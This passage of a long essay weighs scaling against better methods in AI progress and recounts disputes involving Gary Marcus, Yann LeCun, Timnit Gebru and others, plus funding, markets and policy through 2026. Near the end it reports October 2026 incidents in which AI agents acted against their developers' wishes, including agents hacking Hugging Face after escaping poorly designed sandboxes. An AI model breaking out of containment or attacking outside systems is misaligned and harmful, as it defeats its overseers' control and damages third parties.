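Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, credits pretraining with nearly all the gains. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and later training only draws them out. GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, was the first model to make good use of step-by-step reasoning, which led OpenAI to build reasoning models. The company began getting groundbreaking results in mathematics once it used a model with a loss of about 0.76. At the old rate of improvement, reducing the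 loss that much would have taken almost seven years.

This suggests that pretraining and reinforcement learning work together much as Opus 4.5 and Claude Code did, with neither achieving much alone. It does not mean that pretraining produced the steps between GPT-4o and o3, since those models' loss hardly differed. Pachocki attributes the drop in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in both research and compute, which leaves open how much each contributed.

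### How fast methods improve

The usual way to measure progress in methods is to fix a level of performance and track how much the computation needed to reach it falls each year. Hernandez and Brown did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) for the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. By 2019 developers could match it with 44 times less computation, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. On the historical trend, the price of computation would have fallen by a factor of 11 over the same period, and this gain multiplies with the gain from better methods.

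Language models have no single test that works for so long, because they soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by giving each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a steepness α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, capabilities and difficulties can be estimated together, which makes it possible to compare models that were never given the same test. Ho and colleagues then estimated that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The estimate is uncertain, and it counts better data as an improvement in method.

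Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better methods raise efficiency sixfold, the effective total grows 27-fold, and methods account for 54% of that growth on a logarithmic scale (ln 6 / ln 27). The essay *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% or 80% for this share. The share would be higher still for a company whose training runs barely grew.

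### Methods that work only at scale

These calculations treat method and scale as separate, but some methods help more in larger models. Suppose an old design's loss falls as C^−0.04 and a new one's as C^−0.05, with the two equal at some small amount of compute, which we call 1. To match the new design at compute C, the old one needs C^1.25, so the new design reduces the compute needed by a factor of C^0.25. That factor is 1 at the starting point, 5.6 after a thousandfold increase in compute and 32 after a millionfold increase, so a researcher with a small computer would see little reason to switch.

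Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the benefit of some new methods depends on scale. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations one at a time from small models and could explain less than a factor of 10. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of 10. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. When they included that effect, they could account for a factor of 6,930 at large scale. Much of the apparent progress in method would therefore have brought little benefit without scaling, and scaling the older networks would have been far less productive.

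This matters less over short periods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and that the scale of training hardly changes in that time. Such measurements would exaggerate the gains only slightly.

Methods also depend on compute because finding them takes experiments. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the reason and thought much of the speed-up came from AI helping with research.

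Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the speed-up but disputes the explanation. In his model, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If AI doubles the amount of useful labor and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of only 1.46, because testing the extra ideas also takes compute. To double the pace, research compute has to double too. A company with more productive researchers has good reason to buy that compute, and Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic did, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half. His argument relies on this incentive rather than on figures for what Anthropic bought.

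This explains how Kaplan can credit algorithms for most of the progress and still call compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers use compute for many experiments as well as the final training run. Those experiments aren't scaling in the usual sense, because their purpose is to change the method. But improving the method this way still takes a large budget as well as clever ideas.

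### What each camp can fairly claim

Marcus can claim that the most useful AI systems combine neural networks with ordinary programs, as he recommended when many in the field thought it unnecessary. He can also cite Kaplan against anyone who says that bigger training runs produced most of the gains. But he goes too far when he writes that adding bits of symbolic AI can do much more than scaling alone. In the crossed comparisons, the harness sometimes helped a great deal, but a better neural network usually helped at least as much. The algorithmic progress Kaplan describes consists largely of better ways to train neural networks, which supports Sutskever's and Hooker's call for new ideas more than Marcus's call for symbolic AI.

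Believers in scaling can claim that the general-purpose model at the center of these systems improved enormously, and that large budgets made it possible to find many of the better methods and worthwhile to use them. But they can't claim that scaling up the 2020 methods alone would have produced the same gains, because no one has trained a model of GPT-3's design with today's compute, and the evidence on efficiency suggests that it would be far behind current models.

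The companies could settle part of the dispute at little expense. With each release, they could publish scores for the new model in last year's harness and for last year's model in the new harness. A second set of runs, without tools or a code interpreter, would show how much the symbolic parts contribute and whether models are becoming less dependent on them.

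## How researchers and companies treated the critics

Companies have seldom answered their critics with experiments like these. OpenAI's leaders joked about Marcus. Google fired one critic of large models and parted with another, though whether she resigned is disputed. Meta put LeCun under a manager who favored the technology he doubted. But some critics also got a serious public debate, and a few received a billion dollars to build an alternative.

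### Jokes about a wall

A few weeks after Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, an impressive image generator. In April Altman tweeted, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." Greg Brockman posted a picture that DALL-E 2 had made from the essay's title. Marcus's *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* points out that the picture garbled the words. The error illustrated the difficulty of combining parts, which Marcus had been writing about. In May LeCun wrote on Facebook that AI was not hitting a wall, and neither were cars with AI driving aids. Marcus recalled that Musk was still circulating a meme on the subject in June 2024. *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, describes similar disdain for Marcus among the company's staff.

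The jokes rested on the argument that new models were visibly better than old ones. That was a fair answer to the title of Marcus's essay, but not to its main claim that scaling would not be enough. Some researchers did hold the position Marcus was attacking. In the same month as LeCun's post, Nando de Freitas of DeepMind declared that "The Game is Over!" and that what remained was a matter of scale.

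In November 2023 Altman told an audience in Cambridge that the field probably needed another breakthrough beyond language models. Marcus announced that Altman had gone "full Marcus", but conceded that this was an exaggeration after a reader objected.

They clashed again in June 2025, after Altman wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. Marcus posted a picture of Altman's head on a portrait of Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company had deceived its investors. Altman replied that he couldn't tell whether Marcus was "a troll or just extremely intellectually dishonest" and pointed to hundreds of millions of happy users, according to Wilkins in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic*. Marcus answered that he objected only to the hype, not to the product. Both could have been right, because Marcus was attacking forecasts about the successors to ChatGPT, the product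 Altman was defending.

### Two hours in Montreal

Marcus got a very different hearing from Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. They debated for two hours on December 23, 2019, at Mila, the AI institute Bengio founded in Montreal. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the conversation "remarkably civil", even though Marcus had spent the previous year accusing supporters of deep learning of an "imperialist" attitude.

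According to AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020), the two found common ground on hybrid systems but differed over terminology and history. Bengio had just given a talk about extending deep learning from quick recognition to slow, deliberate reasoning. He wanted networks to learn to reason, while Marcus wanted to give them operations on symbols. When Marcus called Bengio's plans a "pivot", Bengio replied with a definition of deep learning broad enough to include them: machines that discover useful internal representations by composing learned features and functions.

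Under that definition, a network that learned to manipulate symbols would be a success for deep learning. If "deep learning" means the networks in use in 2019, the same system would show that Marcus was right to ask for something more. So the two men could agree on what to build and still disagree about who deserved the credit. The arguments over whether Claude Code is neurosymbolic have the same structure.

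The organizers' page for the debate, *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio*, lists five replies and counter-replies from the next nine days. It also lists *The Next Decade in AI*, in which Marcus set out his four steps less than eight weeks after the debate. He had to explain what he wanted in much more detail than an argument on Twitter would have required.

### The complaint against Marcus

Many of Marcus's opponents object to how he argues. Disagreement with his conclusion can't fully explain the hostility toward him, because most researchers in the surveys shared his doubt that scaling would be enough.

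In the 2022 essay announcing his bet about image generators, Scott Alexander described a cycle. A company releases a model, and someone, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at something trivial and says the task takes real understanding. Then a larger model of the same kind does the task, and the critic finds a new failure. Marcus can answer that his examples stand for kinds of error, such as invented facts, and that the kinds persist. But they can persist while becoming a hundred times rarer. If a model gets one answer in a thousand wrong, someone who asks it 100 questions a day will still find a new mistake about every ten days. A steady supply of examples is therefore weak evidence about whether models are improving, and error rates on fresh questions of the same kind would be much better evidence.

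Another complaint is that Marcus counts almost any outcome as a success. When he reread his 2022 essay early in 2025, he acknowledged that there had been one more huge advance, GPT-4, and called this "broadly consistent" with his warnings. He also wrote that reasoning models supported the essay, because he had said new techniques would be necessary and these models used one. He counted the fixed rules that DeepSeek used to grade answers as a victory for neurosymbolic AI. By this standard, either a stall or progress from any new method would vindicate him. Only progress from pure scaling would have counted against him, and companies were always going to change their methods as they scaled. Marcus has kept the same basic recommendation for decades, but he has been generous in deciding which results confirm it.

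Marcus also had a habit of claiming credit. When Bengio said that deep learning had to be extended to reasoning and causality, Marcus posted that he had been saying much the same since 2012. Some researchers took this to mean that the field had come round to his view, which they denied. In *The false glorification of Yann LeCun*, Marcus wrote that he was probably the first person to doubt pure scaling publicly, in 2022, but others had done so earlier. nost's draft about larger language models dates from 2021, and LeCun wrote on Facebook in October 2020 that trying to build intelligent machines by scaling up language models was like trying to reach the moon by building airplanes that fly higher.

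Marcus (2022), in *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?*, had a stronger case when he compared some of LeCun's statements with earlier ones of his own. LeCun had told an interviewer that the field had built a ladder but would not get to the moon on it. Marcus had written in 2012 that "a better ladder doesn’t necessarily get you to the moon". He correctly called it an old parable, since Dreyfus had used a version in 1965 with a man climbing a tree.

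In the same interview, LeCun said that Marcus was a psychologist who had "never contributed anything to AI" and had never written a peer-reviewed paper on it. The claim about peer-reviewed papers was false, and ZDNet, which published the interview, corrected it.

### Two departures from Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team when they worked on the Stochastic Parrots paper with Emily Bender. In November 2020, after the paper had been submitted to a conference, a Google vice president told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru asked who had objected and exactly what they had written. She said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, telling colleagues that their diversity efforts were achieving nothing.

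On December 2 Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately because parts of that email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. She had made a conditional offer to leave at a later date, but Google ended her employment at once, so "fired" seems more accurate.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had reached the company's reviewers only a day before its deadline instead of two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. The criticism about efficiency had some merit, since the paper's best-known figure for carbon emissions later turned out to be far too high. But authors normally fix such faults by revising a paper, and the conference's reviewers accepted this one. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, wrote that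 the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. About 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologized that the episode had led some employees to doubt their place at the company, but he did not say the decision was wrong.

Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and dismissed her on February 19. It said she had broken its security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequality and about Gebru's dismissal. According to news reports, she had used automated scripts to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Both accounts could be true, because collecting such evidence could have broken the rules.

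The paper came out in March with four names on it. According to its acknowledgments, seven people had worked on it, but some had to remove their names because their employer required it. Mitchell appeared as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Google's handling of the paper drew more attention to it.

Bender and her colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" to warn people against trusting fluent text, but people who disagreed with it soon took it up as a joke. Days after ChatGPT came out, Altman tweeted that he was one "and so r u". On November 20, 2026, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported the news about the Riemann hypothesis under the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. He meant it ironically, but many readers on social media didn't notice. Aaronson (2026) wrote in an update that they were scolding him for applying such a demeaning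 term to systems that had just proved the hypothesis.

### LeCun's last years at Meta

LeCun had much more freedom than Gebru. He joined Meta, then called Facebook, in 2013 to start its AI research laboratory, and he publicly doubted language models for years while the company was building its own, called Llama. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, also supported his work on world models.

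The change began with Llama 4, a disappointing language model that Meta released in April 2025. LeCun told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks. He said the results were "fudged a little bit" and that Zuckerberg then lost confidence in everyone involved, as The Decoder reported in *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun also said he had played almost no part in the language models since the first Llama.

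Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026) recounts that in June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its young chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence division. Meta offered some researchers from rival companies as much as $100 million. Wang became LeCun's boss, and LeCun described him as a fast learner with no research experience. LeCun called the new recruits "completely LLM-pilled" and said that many people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, would have liked him to stop calling language models a dead end. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some in the lab LeCun had founded.

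Smith (2025) reported on November 11 that LeCun had told colleagues he was planning to leave Meta. LeCun confirmed it a week later, according to Fortune (2025). He told the *Financial Times* that staying had become "politically difficult". By June 2026 his account was milder. He said Meta's priorities had shifted towards catching up with competitors, and that he had realized he could raise enough money to continue elsewhere.

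This is LeCun's account, and it doesn't show that Meta punished him for his opinions, which Zuckerberg had tolerated for years. Zuckerberg reorganized the company because its language models were falling behind, and he backed people who might improve them. The effect on LeCun was much the same as punishment, since a company in a hurry to build better language models had little use for a chief scientist who thought they were a dead end.

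### Money for dissenters

In March 2026, four months after LeCun announced his departure, AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, the largest first round in European history. Its investors include Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. Chief executive Alexandre LeBrun warned that the company was starting with fundamental research and would not have a product in three months or revenue in six, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.

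Other researchers with doubts about the standard approach raised money at about the same time. Transformer gives these sums:

| Company | Leader | Approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | World models that predict in the abstract | $1.03 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Reinforcement learning without human examples | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | World models that generate scenes | $1 billion |
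| Odyssey | Oliver Cameron | World models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao | Language models joined to symbolic procedures | $13.5 million |

These rounds total about $3.4 billion, less than a quarter of what Meta paid for its stake in Scale AI. Unreasonable Labs, the only neurosymbolic company of the five, received 0.4% of the total. The large sums went to people who still build neural networks that learn from data, and some of them expect to need a lot of scaling. Cameron compared today's world models to GPT-2 and would like them to improve as language models did after GPT-2.

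Brown University (2026) suggested, after a talk by LeCun, that investors seemed to be coming around to his point of view, but they may just have thought the possible return justified the risk. The round valued AMI at $3.5 billion before the new money and about $4.5 billion after it. An investor who gave the company a 5% chance of being worth $100 billion, and otherwise expected to lose everything, would value it at $5 billion, and so could buy shares while thinking LeCun was very probably wrong. Fashion also affects funding, as LeBrun acknowledged when he predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model company to raise money.

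Critics concerned about harm had much less funding. A year after leaving Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from charitable foundations. It could not offer investors a return, and training giant models was never its purpose.

### Former opponents who now partly agree

LeCun and Marcus were once friends. In 2017 they debated at New York University, and LeCun accepted Marcus's list of points on which they agreed. LeCun had once called Marcus his favorite critic, according to Marcus in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*. The friendship broke down in January 2018, when Marcus published his paper on ten problems with deep learning and LeCun dismissed it as "mostly wrong". When Marcus criticized GPT-2 the following year, LeCun accused him of fighting a rearguard action.

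LeCun and Marcus give incompatible accounts of what happened next. LeCun told an interviewer that he had said "from the beginning" that language models were not a path to human-level intelligence (quoted in New Savanna, 2026). Marcus maintains that LeCun became a sharp critic only after November 2022, when Meta withdrew its science model Galactica following three days of controversy, and ChatGPT succeeded two weeks later. Marcus's dating can't be right, because LeCun had made his comparison with high-flying airplanes two years earlier. LeCun had also co-written an essay in August 2022, which Marcus himself quoted that September, arguing that a system trained only on language would never approximate human intelligence. But LeCun's account leaves out how readily he attacked someone who was making a similar point.

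LeCun's mockery in 2022 was more consistent than it looks. He thought language models would fall short but a different kind of deep learning would succeed, so he could reject the essay and still agree with part of it.

When LeCun left Meta, Marcus took his side in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun* and praised him for trying something new. But Marcus expected the approach to fail because he regards LeCun's architecture as another opaque neural network, one that learns its own representations instead of containing explicit knowledge that a system can look up and reason with.

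Marcus had a warmer exchange with Richard Sutton, who wrote The Bitter Lesson. After Sutton criticized language models in his September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Marcus wrote that Sutton had now joined him. Sutton replied on X that Marcus had never been alone, but had been the first "to fight the good fight", and saluted him for it.

They agree only on the conclusion. Marcus wants people to build more knowledge and structure into machines, while Sutton thinks language models already contain too much human knowledge. If three well-known researchers independently reject the claim that scaling is sufficient, that is some reason to doubt it, but it doesn't make any one of their alternatives more likely to work, because the other two researchers disagree with each one.

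### What predicted how critics fared

These cases are few and famous, so any pattern in them is a guess. The critics also differed in several ways at once, though a few comparisons hold at least one factor constant.

Bender and Gebru wrote the same paper, but Bender kept her job because she worked at a university and Google could not dismiss her. As far as anyone has reported, the Google employees who took their names off the paper also kept their jobs. François Chollet was working at Google when he said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by years, and he left that November to start his own company. Unlike these colleagues, Gebru and Mitchell openly challenged how Google treated its staff. Their paper also concerned harms from a kind of model that Google was already using in its search engine, which is more awkward for an employer than a prediction that a rival's research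 will fail.

Critics' rudeness seems to explain less about how they were treated than people assume. Marcus was often rude, but so was LeCun, who said in April 2026 that the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS". In October, by which time he had a billion dollars in funding, he called Dario Amodei "completely deluded" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). The setting may have mattered more, since LeCun in 2017 and Bengio in 2019 were both civil to Marcus in person, and most of the insults came on social media.

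Critics with high standing in the field clearly got a better reception. Sutton said in 2025 that language models were the wrong starting point, and people who disagreed mostly tried to work out what he meant. Marcus was ridiculed for a milder claim in 2022. The timing was different, since several insiders had expressed doubts about scaling by 2025, but Sutton also had a Turing Award and decades of work on methods the companies were using. Marcus came from psychology, which LeCun held against him.

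Having an alternative that could be built seems to have mattered most in whether critics could raise money. LeCun, Silver and Li each had a research program and a record of building systems. Marcus had also proposed an alternative, and had sold a machine learning company to Uber, but he was best known for finding faults in other people's models. Ilya Sutskever fits this explanation less well. He raised $3 billion without telling the public what his idea was, and his record was apparently enough for investors.

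## How the dissent shaped the press, markets and policy

Ridicule from AI researchers did little to shrink Gary Marcus's public audience. In May 2023 he testified alongside Sam Altman in the US Senate, and reporters went on to treat him as the industry's leading critic. They often conflated his claims that scaling would stall, that AI companies would not make money, and that AI was dangerous because it was unreliable, though any of these could be true without the others.

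### The Senate hearing

On May 16, 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT came out, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. According to the official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Marcus based his case mainly on the unreliability of AI systems. He described a chatbot that had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. The more often this happened, he said, the more easily anyone could dismiss real evidence as fake. He said AGI was "not that close", perhaps 50 years away, but he wanted action at once because millions of people were already using flawed systems.

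Marcus's request for more openness about training data came directly from his technical work. When Senator Richard Blumenthal raised the idea of "nutrition labels" for AI, Marcus said the biggest scientific challenge was understanding how models generalize. If a test question was in a model's training data, the model may have only memorized the answer, so outsiders cannot judge a model without knowing what it was trained on. He also asked for independent scientists to examine models before release, as in a clinical trial. He wanted a Cabinet-level agency and suggested an international research body for AI safety, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN.

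The senators picked up Marcus's language. Blumenthal, who had introduced him as having anticipated many of AI's limitations "decades in advance", repeated his phrase "perfect storm" and changed his image of a bull in a china shop to a bomb in a china shop. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, cited his warning that democracy was threatened and asked which agency could respond. It is less clear whether Marcus changed anyone's mind, because Altman was also asking for regulation, and TechCrunch noted that the senators focused largely on Altman.

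Press coverage of the Senate hearing focused on the agreement between Marcus, a critic, and the companies. Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* (2023) described this agreement as a "green light" for federal regulation, and Gizmodo's *An AI Skeptic Agreed With Altman* emphasized their shared support for a new agency. TIME printed Marcus's testimony as an essay, *In the Rush to AI, We Can’t Afford to Trust Big Tech*.

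The hearing led to little legislation. Tech Policy Press reported on further hearings that September and on a bill by Blumenthal and Josh Hawley to deny AI companies the immunity that websites have for what their users post. Congress did not pass the bill or create the agency before its term ended. Two years after the hearing, Altman had abandoned his calls for caution, according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025). But the warning about invented evidence soon proved justified. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up.

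### The slowdown reports of November 2024

On November 9, 2024, the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic a few days later. The investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Marcus later cited the remark as one of the first signs of a wall. Altman answered on X that "there is no wall", and five weeks later OpenAI announced o3.

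The reports relied on unnamed employees, but OpenAI has since published figures that make it possible to check them. It released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The model had a lower pretraining loss than GPT-4o, so a bigger pretraining run still helped. But Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss continued to fall only slowly for another year. The evidence supports both the reporters' claim that pretraining was progressing slowly and Altman's claim that it had not hit a wall.

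Reasoning models were improving quickly when the headlines appeared, with almost no change in pretraining loss, so anyone who concluded that AI as a whole was stalling was already wrong. Marcus discussed these models in his February 2025 commentary and expected them to help for a while, mainly in mathematics and coding.

### DeepSeek and the price of a good model

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 and that anyone could download. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry.

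Many reports said R1 had cost under $6 million. That figure came from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model underneath R1, and covered only V3's training, which took 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about $5.6 million at an assumed $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in the paper that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek had still made real gains in efficiency.

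The episode supported Hooker's view that better methods can replace a lot of computing power. It was not evidence that AI had stopped improving, since a fairly small company had just matched a new kind of model within months. Investors feared that good AI would become cheap, which was close to Marcus's argument that competition would drive prices down because everybody knew basically the same recipe.

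But cheap models don't necessarily reduce demand for chips. If an answer takes a tenth of the computation and people ask for 20 times as many answers, demand doubles. The large technology companies later increased their spending, and Nvidia's shares ended 2025 more than a third higher than they started it.

### GPT-5 and the 95%

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Users complained that the system for choosing between a fast model and a reasoning model often chose badly, and that older models they liked had disappeared. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *‘It’s almost tragic’* that Altman admitted OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the release and said that smart people in a bubble get overexcited about "a kernel of truth". Altman also told the same reporters that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time, which he evidently thought was compatible with a bubble.

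Within two weeks the press was linking the story to a report from MIT, which found that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had brought no measurable return. The report drew on 52 interviews, a survey of 153 business leaders and a review of about 300 public projects. Lichtenberg's article presented the backlash as validating what Marcus had been saying for years. But the 95% figure measured whether early projects had made money, not whether GPT-5 was better than GPT-4, and a pilot of a good tool can fail because the company introduced it badly.

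METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated that GPT-5 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person two and a quarter hours, up from an hour and a half for o3. That increase was in line with the existing trend. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had taken less computation to train than GPT-4.5, so its disappointing launch was weak evidence of what a larger training run would achieve.

The impression of a stall lasted for months. In February 2026, Stephan wrote in *„Investoren werden sehr viel Geld verlieren“*, an interview with Marcus in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, that more and more people in the industry were coming to agree with Marcus. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster that same month.

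### Whether AI improves and whether it pays

Marcus's financial forecast needs to be tested separately from his technical claims. A company can build better AI every year and still lose money if rivals match each model within months and customers switch to the cheapest. It could also make good profits from models that had stopped improving, because it would no longer have to pay to train new ones.

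He made the forecast in August 2023, when he asked whether generative AI might be a financial "dud". He reasoned that companies using similar techniques and data would have no lasting technical advantage, so price wars would make profits hard to earn. He also thought unreliability would keep customers from paying much. That last point does depend on the technology, so more reliable models would weaken it.

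Marcus has been less successful with timing. In June 2026 Marcus, in *The Generative AI Fizzle™*, suggested a slow decline instead of a crash and wrote, "Tulips didn’t disappear; astronomical tulip prices did." In October Marcus (2026), in *Could this be the Frontier Labs’ WeWork moment?*, noted that OpenAI had cut its revenue forecast by $20 billion and postponed its stock market listing to 2027. These are his main warnings since 2025:

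| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | "Expect a major correction, possibly soon" | Nvidia was down by a third for the year in April, then recovered |
| April 2025 | The bubble "might possibly finally be deflating" | Nvidia reached record highs within months |
| September 2025 | Excitement over Oracle's deal with OpenAI was "peak bubble" | Oracle had fallen about 61% by mid-November 2026 |
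| October 2026 | OpenAI probably shouldn't list at $1 trillion, or Anthropic at $2 trillion | Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion and soon rose above $2 trillion |
| November 2026 | The bubble looked to be popping | Undecided |

On November 13, Marcus (2026) pointed out in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that in six months Nvidia had fallen 29% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, 54%. He conceded that inflated valuations had "persisted a *lot* longer than I expected" and that he could be wrong again. He wrote that Anthropic had hoped for a $2 trillion valuation and would now be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. Three days later, in *Game over, man?*, Marcus (2026) wrote that it looked like "game over" for the current bubble and doubted that selling Anthropic's shares would be easy.

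On November 19 Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record, raising about $81 billion. The Associated Press reported that the shares, sold at $83, rose 17% on the first day, giving the company a value of roughly $1.75 trillion. At the offer price, the company was therefore worth about $1.5 trillion, the sum Marcus had named. According to Fortune, the shares fell below $83 within a week, but on December 4 they were about 45% above that price, giving the company a value of more than $2 trillion.

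Neither the slide nor the rebound shows whether these companies will be profitable in the long run. Marcus himself attributed much of the slide to the midterm elections and a change of leadership at Nvidia, which had been financing many of its own customers. Anthropic's offering covered only about 5% of the company, so relatively few buyers set the price for all of it. Share prices also reflect forecasts of future profits. If investors eventually pay 25 times annual profit for a mature company, a value of $1.5 trillion would require annual profits of $60 billion.

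Marcus wrote that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had never been demonstrably profitable, apart from one unusual quarter at Anthropic, and that the Claude 5.5 models had reportedly cost $10 billion to develop. Anthropic now has to publish its accounts regularly. A few years of accounts that include the cost of each new generation of models would be a far better test of his argument than another swing in share prices.

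### Opposite policies from the same doubt

Marcus thinks AI is far from human-level intelligence and wants strict regulation. Yann LeCun also thinks AI is far from that level, but he uses this to argue against fears of extinction and rules based on them. In October 2023 he told the Financial Times that the debate over existential risk was premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. The next year he opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm.

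Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a different reason, though one that also reflected doubt about the importance of scale. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Sara Hooker had made a similar case that summer against rules based on computing power.

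White House officials drew a more comforting conclusion from GPT-5. Two days after its release, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", because the leading models had similar abilities and none had raced ahead by improving itself. His colleague Sriram Krishnan soon called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said it was now "effectively proven wrong". One release could not prove that, especially one that used less computation than its predecessor. METR later estimated that AI's help with research had sped up Anthropic's progress, which also counts against the officials' conclusion. The leading companies were still fairly close together, as Sacks had observed, but that was little reason to dismiss self-improvement.

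LeCun has not changed his mind about the danger. In October 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which agents acted against their developers' wishes, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that he called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He added that many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. If he is right, his explanation strongly supports rules about sandboxes, though it also gives people less reason to panic.

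It also shows a weakness in measuring danger by distance from human-level AI. An agent can break into a website even if it can't learn to drive in 20 hours. LeCun's measure is more relevant to extinction, since most accounts of how AI could cause it assume much broader abilities. Later that month, *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026) listed scams, disinformation and a wave of hacks that some people called "Black October" among the technology's harms. Marcus thought no more highly of language models than LeCun did, but he was far more worried about them.

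### The refutation that wasn't

In November 2026, on the day Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a woman who described herself as a doctoral student in physics posted that she had found a potentially fatal flaw in it. Four accounts with about 867,000 followers in total shared one of her posts. Singal thinks the attention may have moved prediction markets slightly. He found that she had left her university's physics program in 2017, and that she claimed on her website to have solved the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem and several other famous problems.

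The answer to her claim was public within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's mathematical library.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

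A real refutation would have to show which check had failed. Two days later the woman still insisted that the code did not prove the hypothesis.

Anthropic and Alpöge had given people some reason to be suspicious. The proof had no version that a human could read, and the announcement came a day after the company's stock market debut. Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* reports that Alpöge admitted the timing was terrible but denied any cynical motive. The proof could not have raised the offer price, because Anthropic had already sold the shares, but it could have helped anyone who still held them.

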